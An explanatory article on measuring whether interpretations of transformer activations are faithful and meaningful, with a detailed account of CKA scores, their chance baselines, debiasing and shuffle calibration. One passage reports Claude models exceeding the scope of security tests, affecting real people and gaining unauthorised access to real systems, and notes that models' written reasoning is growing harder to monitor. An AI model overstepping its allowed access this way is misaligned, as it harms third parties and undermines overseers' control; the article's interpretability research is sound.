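# Measuring whether interpretations of transformer representations are faithful and meaningful

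## What an interpretation of a transformer is and why it cannot simply be checked

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network. When the network processes text, it computes further numbers, called activations, and uses them to calculate the next word. Nobody designed the activations or can read them directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent, mostly by training a second tool to translate them. Such a tool returns an answer even when there is nothing to find, so researchers also need metrics to judge the answer.

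### From tokens to a matrix

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each token in a learned table. In a large model d runs into the thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

new x = x + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Attention brings in information from other tokens (only earlier ones in most language models). The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a bank of small units called neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires on the current text. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then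 converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector of d numbers at one layer and one token position. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the word "keys" has one activation at layer 10 and another at layer 11, and "cabinet" has its own activation at each of these layers.

One vector is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. So a researcher picks a layer and a position, say the last token, runs n texts through the model, and stacks the n activations into a matrix with n rows, one per text, and d columns. For 500 sentences and d = 4,096, the matrix holds about two million numbers. It is the layer's representation of those texts, and it depends on the choice of texts as well as on the layer.

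A single column need not stand for anything on its own, because the next layer works with weighted sums of all d numbers. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of reading the columns one at a time. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the dot product x·v measures how far the activation x extends along it.

### Four kinds of learned interpretation

An interpretation is a claim about what an activation, or part of one, stands for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which argues for studying neurons, notes that most current tools work with learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words. Alignment maps, which tie activations to the steps of a small algorithm, are another kind of interpretation.

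The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations, so it can find only properties that someone has chosen to label. For example, a researcher labels sentences by whether their subject is singular or plural, then fits weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive for plurals and negative for singulars, where x is a layer's activation vector. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the researcher concludes that the layer encodes grammatical number.

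A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ Wz + b

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers, and W is a matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions. The vector z has one entry per column, giving the amount of that direction in the sum, and it is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every input. A second learned part, the encoder, calculates z from x. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren et al., 2024) describes SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each had a dictionary of 3,072 directions and could use a fixed number of them at a time, from 6 in the sparsest SAE to 30 in the least sparse. An SAE feature is one dictionary direction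 together with the rule for when it is active. Suppose one feature is active mainly on legal contracts. A person, or another language model, reads the texts that activate it most and labels it "contracts". The label is a separate claim, added after the SAE has supplied the direction.

To build an alignment map, researchers start with an algorithm that they suspect the model follows. For the prompt "3 + 4 + 5 =", a natural algorithm calculates S = 3 + 4 and then S + 5. The alignment map is a learned function that picks out the part of an activation that carries S, for instance a few directions at layer 12 on the second number. Interpreting a model with an alignment map involves a stronger claim than using a probe, because it implies that S has a specific role in the model's calculation.

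The last kind is a text description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's activations in English in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

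### Why there is no answer key

People can check an image classifier's answers because they know which photographs show cats, but they have no comparable answers for what a language model represents internally. A programmer who names a variable `total` records what it holds. Training only adjusts weights to improve predictions, so the model ends up with whatever internal representations help, without labels for what they mean. Marks and colleagues identify this lack of ground truth as the difficulty in evaluating SAEs, and describe the usual scores as proxies.

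The probe's labels are no exception, because they describe the sentences. They establish that "keys" is plural, but not whether the model uses that fact.

Text descriptions can be partly checked, where they make claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that named a particular king when the text had only referred to his dynasty, an error anyone with the text can catch. But they also used descriptions to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test without mentioning it, and here they concede that no ground truth exists, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs. They instead constructed inputs that resembled tests to varying degrees and checked whether the measurement rose and fell accordingly. This evidence is indirect, as is almost all the evidence the field offers.

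Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an interpretation is right by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the interpretation. They also reject tests against the correct answers to a task, because those answers reflect what a model should do, and an interpretation must account for the model's mistakes too.

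An interpretation's usefulness also doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights gave a false account of the model's reasoning.

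Agreement between tools is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Marks and colleagues trained two SAEs on artificial activations built from 512 chosen features, so they knew the correct features, which are usually unknown. Features that both SAEs learned tended to match the original ones (the correlation was 0.625). But in some runs, about 15 features in each SAE closely resembled features in the other and matched none of the original 512.

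This has become a practical problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

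The other pressure comes from investigations. Lindsey writes that these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns security tests by a British government institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after instructions that described a simulation with no internet access. It matters a good deal whether the models represented their targets as simulated. A transcript shows only what a model wrote, and an answer read from its activations is only as reliable as the evidence that the reading is correct.

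### Faithful and meaningful

Jacovi and Goldberg's main complaint was that researchers conflated plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

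The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility was drawn for explanations of single predictions and needs a small adjustment for activations. An interpretation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, whether or not anyone finds it readable. It is meaningful if it corresponds to a concept that a person can state and recognise in new cases. Meaningfulness requires more than plausibility, because a fluent description can convince a reader without helping them recognise the concept in new texts.

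A toy model shows how faithfulness and meaningfulness can diverge. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the rest of the model computes its output as 3x₂. Suppose also that x₁ is 1 for every French text and 0 for every other text. A probe for French will score 100 percent, and anybody can apply the label to a new text. But changing x₁ to 0 in a French text doesn't change the output, so the label "French" explains nothing about what the model computes. Each unit added to x₂ raises the output by 3, yet the texts on which x₂ is high may share nothing that anyone can put into words.

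Real models can contain directions like x₁, because each layer adds to the residual stream and later layers need not use everything in it. The evidence suggests a range, with directions that later layers ignore entirely at one end. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, 2026) reports that SAE features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects. Hoang removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few features had a consistent effect along one line. Many of the others affected the output in ways that varied with the context, so a label that correctly describes when a feature is active can be a poor guide to what the feature does.

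In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) study cases like x₂, a direction with an effect but no name. They write M for the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those in M that people can adequately relate to a concept. They call the part of M outside H the xeno-semantic space. They argue that finite descriptions are countable but the possible ways of dividing an infinite space of internal states are not, so some divisions must lack a description. However, they acknowledge that a real network has finitely many states, so every division has a description in principle, even if it is impossibly long. They also grant that most of these divisions are arbitrary and that no model uses them. The argument shows that nameless representations could exist but leaves open whether any do.

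Their point about method is stronger. Probes need labels, and other techniques start from a trait somebody can already describe, so a long record of finding familiar concepts inside models partly reflects where people have looked. They imagine a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" describes it closely but not exactly. To count as a candidate, such a feature would have to appear reliably across contexts and have stable effects when researchers changed it, while every attempt at a label stayed weak or unstable.

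That example is hypothetical, but a real one suggests caution about calling anything nameless. In the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that pushes the output towards the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the evangelist John. An automatically generated description of what makes the neuron fire leaves out the name. Anyone who relied on that description would have missed an ordinary concept, which the researchers found by looking at what the neuron adds to the output.

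### Four questions for a metric

Without a definition of faithfulness, researchers have relied on assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That is hard to believe as stated, because two programs can sort every list identically using different procedures. Another assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. It underlies a more useful test, in which researchers delete the words that supposedly mattered and see whether the prediction changes.

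They also advise against classifying interpretations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An interpretation simplifies the model, so it must go wrong on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. They prefer to ask how faithful an interpretation is, for which model and on which inputs. Answering that requires a score, and the scores in use measure four different things.

One test of an interpretation is whether it matches the representation's geometry, meaning the distances and angles between its rows. If a layer organises sentences by grammatical number, plural sentences should be closer to other plural sentences than to singular ones. Similarity scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, measure how alike two such geometries are.

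One test is whether an interpretation keeps the information in the activation it describes. A researcher reconstructs the activation from the interpretation and measures what was lost. Accurate reconstruction is necessary for some purposes but never sufficient because, as Marks and colleagues point out, a network that copied its input would reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything.

A faithful interpretation should predict how changing the activations while the model runs affects its output. If some directions carry S = 7 in the addition example, then replacing their contents with those from a prompt where S = 9 should raise the model's answer by exactly 2. Such changes give the most direct evidence of faithfulness because only they test how the model uses what its activations contain, whereas geometry and information concern only the contents themselves.

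To test whether a feature matches a concept that people can state, researchers commonly give a person or a language model only the feature's label and ask them to predict how active the feature will be on unseen text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and it is evidence about whether the interpretation is meaningful.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports on toy models with planted features, where one SAE reached a recovery precision of 1.00, meaning that the directions it learned pointed at the right planted features. But an SAE can learn the right direction and still miss the feature, if its encoder never activates that direction when the feature is present. The paper also describes an intervention that failed to detect a real effect. The geometric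 score was rightly independent of a direction's sign, since a feature and its exact negative match equally well, but the sign determines which way an intervention pushes the activation. In one check, the learned direction pointed opposite to its planted feature, so the intervention pushed the activation the wrong way, into a region where the model's output stage sets every negative value to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0.0, even though the feature did influence the output.

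## How a CKA score is calculated

Two representations of the same texts are hard to compare column by column. They may differ in width, and even when the widths match, column 7 of one has no particular connection with column 7 of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided this problem by comparing pairs of texts within each representation. If one representation puts texts 1 and 2 close together and text 3 far away, this comparison shows whether the other does the same. CKA combines the results for all pairs into one number.

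### From two matrices to one number

CKA compares two representations, X and Y, each with n rows, where row i of both comes from the same input. The first step is to centre each column by subtracting its average from its entries. Without this step, a large offset shared by all activations would make all inputs look similar.

We then form a Gram matrix for each representation, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of rows i and j of X. It is positive if inputs i and j move the activation away from its average in similar directions, and negative if they move it in opposite directions. K and L are both n × n, so their sizes match even if X and Y have different widths. They also capture the geometry of the representations. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) shows that the distances between the rows of X completely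 determine its centred Gram matrix.

Finally, treat K and L as two long lists of n² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 when the two Gram matrices are identical apart from a positive scaling factor, and 0 when no column of X correlates with any column of Y on these inputs.

Papers usually define CKA through the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

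HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries all equal 1/n, and multiplying by it does the centring. There is also a short form:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

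The two forms agree. If the columns are centred, H changes nothing, so tr(KHLH) equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change its trace, so this equals tr(YᵀXXᵀY), the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, or ‖XᵀY‖². Similarly, HSIC(K, K) gives ‖XᵀX‖² and HSIC(L, L) gives ‖YᵀY‖². Taking the square root in the denominator leaves ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖, and the factors of (n − 1)² cancel. Because K and L are symmetric, tr(KL) also equals Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of the cosine.

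The short form is often more practical because the size of XᵀY doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In one test, Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens, for which a single Gram matrix would have 5.7 billion entries.

### A strong feature and a weak one

Take four inputs: a French question, a French statement, an English question and an English statement. Let e = (1, 1, −1, −1) record the language and h = (1, −1, 1, −1) record whether the input is a question. Suppose the model's activation consists of two numbers, 3e and h. The four activations are then (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and both columns already average zero. The Gram matrix is K = 9eeᵀ + hhᵀ:

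| | French question | French statement | English question | English statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French question | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| French statement | 8 | 10 | −10 | −8 |
| English question | −8 | −10 | 10 | 8 |
| English statement | −10 | −8 | 8 | 10 |

An interpretation that captures only the language has Y = e. Its Gram matrix L has 1 for every pair in the same language and −1 for every other pair. The entry-by-entry products of K and L sum to 36 in each row, or 144 in total. The squared entries of K sum to 1,312, whose square root is 4√82, and those of L sum to 16, whose square root is 4. The score is 144 / (4√82 × 4) = 9/√82 ≈ 0.99.

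If the interpretation captures only whether the input is a question, then Y = h. The products in each row sum to 10 − 8 − 8 + 10 = 4, for a total of 16, so the score is 16 / (4√82 × 4) = 1/√82 ≈ 0.11.

The model may still use both features equally. Suppose the next layer computes x₁/3 + x₂, which is e + h. Switching from English to French then raises the output by 2, and so does switching from a statement to a question. The scores differ because the language feature is three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the Gram matrix. Kornblith and colleagues derive that, in general, linear CKA weights the match between a direction in X and a direction in Y by the product of the variances along them.

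### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating a representation doesn't change its CKA score. A rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity, so the new Gram matrix is XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The same is true of reflections and any reordering of the columns. Doubling every activation multiplies K by four, but the four cancels in the cosine, so the score doesn't change. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that ignoring rotation makes no sense when the axes have meanings, as in word representations built with an axis running from "dark" to "bright". Many interpretations are claims about particular directions, and CKA can't confirm that a label belongs to one direction rather than another.

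Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. The representations (3e, h) and (e, 3h) contain the same two features, and both features can be recovered exactly from either one, but their CKA is 18/82 ≈ 0.22. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives the formula 2M/(M² + 1) for such pairs, where M is the ratio of the two features' weights in the Gram matrix, which is 9 here. The score falls towards 0 as M grows.

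Researchers have disagreed about whether a similarity score should change when a representation is stretched. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should not, because a network's weights can compensate for the stretching. If a layer multiplies its input X by weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix A.

Kornblith and colleagues gave two answers. They proved that a score unaffected by every such A can't distinguish between representations of full rank that are at least as wide as the number of inputs. With 500 sentences and activations of 4,096 numbers, such a score would be the same for nearly every pair of representations. They also argued that scale carries information, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance, and networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar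 high-variance directions. This is a good reason to use CKA to compare trained networks. But somebody testing an interpretation needs to know whether a low-variance direction matters to the model's output, and the argument doesn't show that it matters little.

### How the linear version became standard

The dot product is one way to measure how similar two inputs are. CKA works with any kernel, which is a similarity function k that meets certain mathematical conditions, by setting Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The main alternative is the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart. When the bandwidth σ is small, only close neighbours have values well above 0.

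Researchers on kernel methods were using CKA by 2002, before it was applied to neural networks, and its linear version is the same as the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976. Until 2019, people comparing networks relied largely on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of the columns of X and of Y that correlate as strongly as possible.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test, for which they trained ten image-recognition networks of identical design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, taking activations at four points in each sublayer. The percentages of correct matches below include results from one of those points, just after the sublayer's output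 joins the residual stream.

| Score | Image networks | Transformers, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 × median distance) | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |

The results on image networks strongly supported CKA. Kornblith and colleagues used the linear kernel by default because the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) knew of only two published papers that had applied a nonlinear kernel to neural representations, one of them the 2019 paper itself. By 2024, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe called the linear kernel "virtually ubiquitous". The transformer results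 give less reason to use it by default. CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points, and in the residual stream the choice of kernel changed the result by almost 25 percentage points.

Unlike RBF CKA, linear CKA has no bandwidth (σ) to set. In the image networks, RBF CKA matched only 80.6 percent of layers when σ was 0.2 times the median distance between inputs, against 99.3 percent at 0.8 times. Alvarez explains that the two kernels often agree because RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as σ grows, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/σ². Some recent work still uses the RBF kernel. For example, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test whether a model arranges examples of an abstract rule the same way after a complete change of vocabulary.

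### Three comparisons offered as evidence

Y can be any matrix with one row per input, not just a matrix of activations. The claim that a high score supports depends on what Y contains.

Y can be a reconstruction of X. For instance, *ReLMCodec* (2026) uses linear CKA to measure how much of the geometry of a set of speech features a learned adaptation preserves. Y can also be the set of sparse vectors z that a sparse autoencoder uses to encode the activations X. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this comparison for CLIP, a model that represents images and text together, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of near neighbours.

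A high score here is evidence that the reconstruction keeps the inputs in roughly the same arrangement, chiefly along directions of high variance. In the four-input example, a reconstruction that lost h altogether would still score 0.99. CKA also misses changes that could affect the next layer. Halving or rotating every reconstructed activation leaves the score at 1, even though the next layer's weights suit the original sizes and directions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point about linear readouts. Even if a newly trained readout can recover a property from the reconstruction, the rest of the model has not been retrained and may process the reconstruction differently. *Mind the Tail* (2026) therefore adds a direct check for an image model, feeding the reconstructions through the remaining layers and measuring how far the predictions change.

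Y can also be a matrix with a column of values for each concept. A high score then means that the concepts account for most of the arrangement of the inputs. A low score is much weaker evidence that the activations lack the concepts, since h scores 0.11 even though a probe could read it from them perfectly. A correct and complete list of concepts can even score lower than an incomplete one. Y = (e, h) scores 10/√164 ≈ 0.78, while e alone scores 0.99. Multiplying the e column by 3 would raise the score to 1, but the researcher would have to know the right scale in advance.

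Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, build this comparison into training. They train a forecasting model to minimise a weighted sum of its prediction error and a penalty for low CKA. The penalty pushes one part of a layer to resemble the hour of the day and another to resemble the forecasts of a simple linear model. A high score after this training shows that the penalty worked. They also edited the part trained to resemble the hour, which corrected the forecasts when the timestamps in the data shifted. This is better evidence that the model uses the hour.

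The remaining option is to compare one model's activations with another's, because an interpretation established in one model might carry over to a second that arranges inputs in the same way. The meaning of the score depends on how the models differ. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares 25 small language models, trained on five collections of text with five random seeds per collection. It treats CKA between seeds as a measure of reproducibility and CKA between collections as a measure of how distinct the representations are.

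Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many possible tasks. Two representations can have a high average and still disagree on the one property that an interpretation concerns. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) show in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that similarity measures based on CKA violate the triangle inequality, so a researcher can't safely pass an interpretation along a chain of models. For instance, the representation (e, h) scores 0.71 with e and 0.71 with h, but e and h score 0 with each other.

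A high CKA score between two models is also poor evidence that they reason alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. It divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In the middle layers, pairs of models scored higher when their answers differed (0.951) than when they agreed (0.906). Models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained models, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect anything the models have learned.

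## What can make a CKA score misleading

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and unrelated representations can score almost 0.9 with 500 texts and 4,096 numbers per activation. A high score can also come from a single strong feature that two representations share. Retraining a network can change its CKA scores a lot while barely changing its outputs.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n independent products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the square of the entry averages n. XᵀY has d² entries, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd².

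XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n each, and roughly d² other entries whose squares average n. Hence ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ dn² + d²n = nd(n + d), and ‖YᵀY‖² is about the same. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d/(n + d)

For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000 this is about 0.80. It falls to 0.29 with 10,000 texts and 0.04 with 100,000.

The agreement comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which hold each text's dot product with itself. These entries are about 4,096 here, while the others scatter around zero with a typical size of 64. With 1,000 texts, the diagonal contributes 80 percent of the sum of squared entries. It is nearly the same in K and L, so most of the score comes from each text's similarity to itself.

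Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the baseline. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling the rows of one matrix:

average shuffled CKA = √(PR(K) × PR(L)) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio, PR(K) = (tr K)² / ‖K‖², measures the number of effective dimensions. It equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. If both representations have 50 effective dimensions, 1,000 texts give a baseline of only 0.05. But even a very simple comparison can be misleading when there are few inputs. In the four-input example from the previous section, the language labels scored 0.99 against the activations. The formula gives a baseline of 0.37, and one in three shuffles also scores 0.99 because it reproduces the language labels or their exact negatives.

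Murphy and colleagues showed how chance agreement can distort CKA scores in a real comparison. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people viewing the same pictures. With magnetic recordings (MEG), uncorrected CKA was the same whether each recording was paired with the right picture or a random one. With fMRI scans, the right pairing scored only slightly higher.

They recommend debiased CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself. It replaces every HSIC in the CKA formula with an estimate due to Song and colleagues:

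HSIC = [tr(K̃L̃) + ΣK̃ × ΣL̃ / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σ(K̃L̃) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and Σ before a matrix means the sum of all its entries. The first term compares pairs of different inputs, and the other two do the centring. The debiased score averages zero over all shuffles, and with 1,000 texts it is typically about 0.0014 from zero. On the brain data, it was zero for shuffled pairs. For correct pairs, it was slightly positive with fMRI but still zero with MEG, so the apparent match with the MEG recordings was an artefact.

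Debiased CKA can instead be too low when researchers record only some of the columns. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in brain recordings, where electrodes reach a small fraction of the neurons. If both representations have γ effective dimensions and the researcher records Q neurons from each, the score is multiplied by about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/Q). Two perfectly matching representations with γ = 300 and Q = 200 would score about 0.40. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for both missing columns and too few inputs. Researchers can record every column in a transformer, so the correction for missing columns matters mainly when a comparison uses a sample of neurons.

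### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that needs no formula for the baseline and works with any similarity score:

1. Calculate the score s for the correctly paired matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that texts no longer line up with those in X, and calculate the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times to collect a set of null scores.
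3. Sort the null scores together with s and take the value 95 percent of the way up as a threshold, τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale the score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

Shuffling preserves the geometry of each matrix and breaks only the link between them, so the null scores reflect only chance agreement. A raw score of 0.86 is adjusted to 0.26 if the threshold is 0.81, but to 0.85 if the threshold is 0.05. Unrelated representations get an adjusted score above zero at most 5 percent of the time. The p-value is the share of all scores, counting the raw score s along with the null scores, that are at least as high as s. With 200 shuffles, it can't fall below 1/201.

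The guarantee assumes that the texts are interchangeable. If the data contain ten paraphrases of each sentence, shuffling the texts freely also breaks up the groups of paraphrases, which makes the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve such groups.

Searching over layers is another way to get a high score by chance. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will exceed the average one. Deeper models therefore tend to look more alike. To correct for this, researchers can apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, compare all the pairs again, and record the highest score as a single null score. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough. When Gröger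 and colleagues tried that on random data, the result still rose with the number of layers.

### Whether models converge

These corrections bear on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model handles images and the other text. If this is true, interpretations should carry over more easily between strong models.

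Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 1,024 captioned images, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each pair they took the highest score over all layers, then measured how strongly this score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
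| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last score is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is about 1 percent regardless of model width. After calibration, all 204 pairs remained above chance on both CKA and shared neighbours, but much of the evidence that CKA rises with capability disappeared. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

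In October 2026 Shi and colleagues replied that this and other studies had reached conflicting conclusions because they applied different criteria. If every distance is the same in two models, every input's neighbours are too, but the reverse isn't true. Stretching large distances more than small ones lowers CKA without changing any input's neighbours. This is a sound point about the scores, but it doesn't seem to explain the difference between these particular models. When Shi and colleagues fitted the distances in one model to those in another, allowing for uneven stretching explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy than a straight-line fit did.

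Their more damaging objection concerns the calibration of the highest score. They found that the threshold follows the largest chance baseline among all the layer pairs, which belongs to the layers with the most effective dimensions. Suppose that from a small model to a large one the highest raw score rises from 0.30 to 0.34, while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The calibrated score then falls from 0.22 to 0.18. Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with model size within four families of language models, using a rank correlation:

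| Family | Highest CKA, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

At two layers chosen in advance, the middle one and the last, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families, though LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, so the evidence for them is thin. The trend also depends on how the activations are prepared. At BLOOMZ's middle layer, after subtracting the average shuffled score, clipping extreme values before normalising the activations gave a trend of 0.70, while normalising alone gave −1.00. The trend for shared neighbours also reversed.

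The papers also report different results for debiased CKA. Calibration removed its trend in the first study and changed it by 0.06 or less in the second. One study measured the trend by capability across three model families and the other by size within each family, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Whether models converge on distances remains an open question. When using CKA to support an interpretation, it is safer to choose the layers before looking at the scores, because a calibrated maximum can rank two models in the wrong order even when its test for chance agreement is valid.

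### When one feature dominates

In the four-input example, a feature with little variance barely affected the score. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether training alone produces such differences in variance. They trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

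*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the outputs and the hard one about 5 percent, even though each feature determines one output. The network used both features. Pushing the activations along the direction for one feature could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every list without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

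Part of the imbalance arises because the network learns the easy feature sooner. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also calculate whether a sum is odd in several ways, which produce different patterns of activation and so spread the variance over more directions. Transformers showed similar imbalances, and features they had to output earlier in a sequence tended to take up more variance. But one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier for it to learn. So it isn't safe to correct a score by assuming that the weak features are the difficult ones.

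Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared them with representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA that correlates the distances between inputs in two representations. Two networks that both calculated whether sums were odd or even scored as less similar to each other than to a network that calculated only easy features, even though the first two computed more similar functions.

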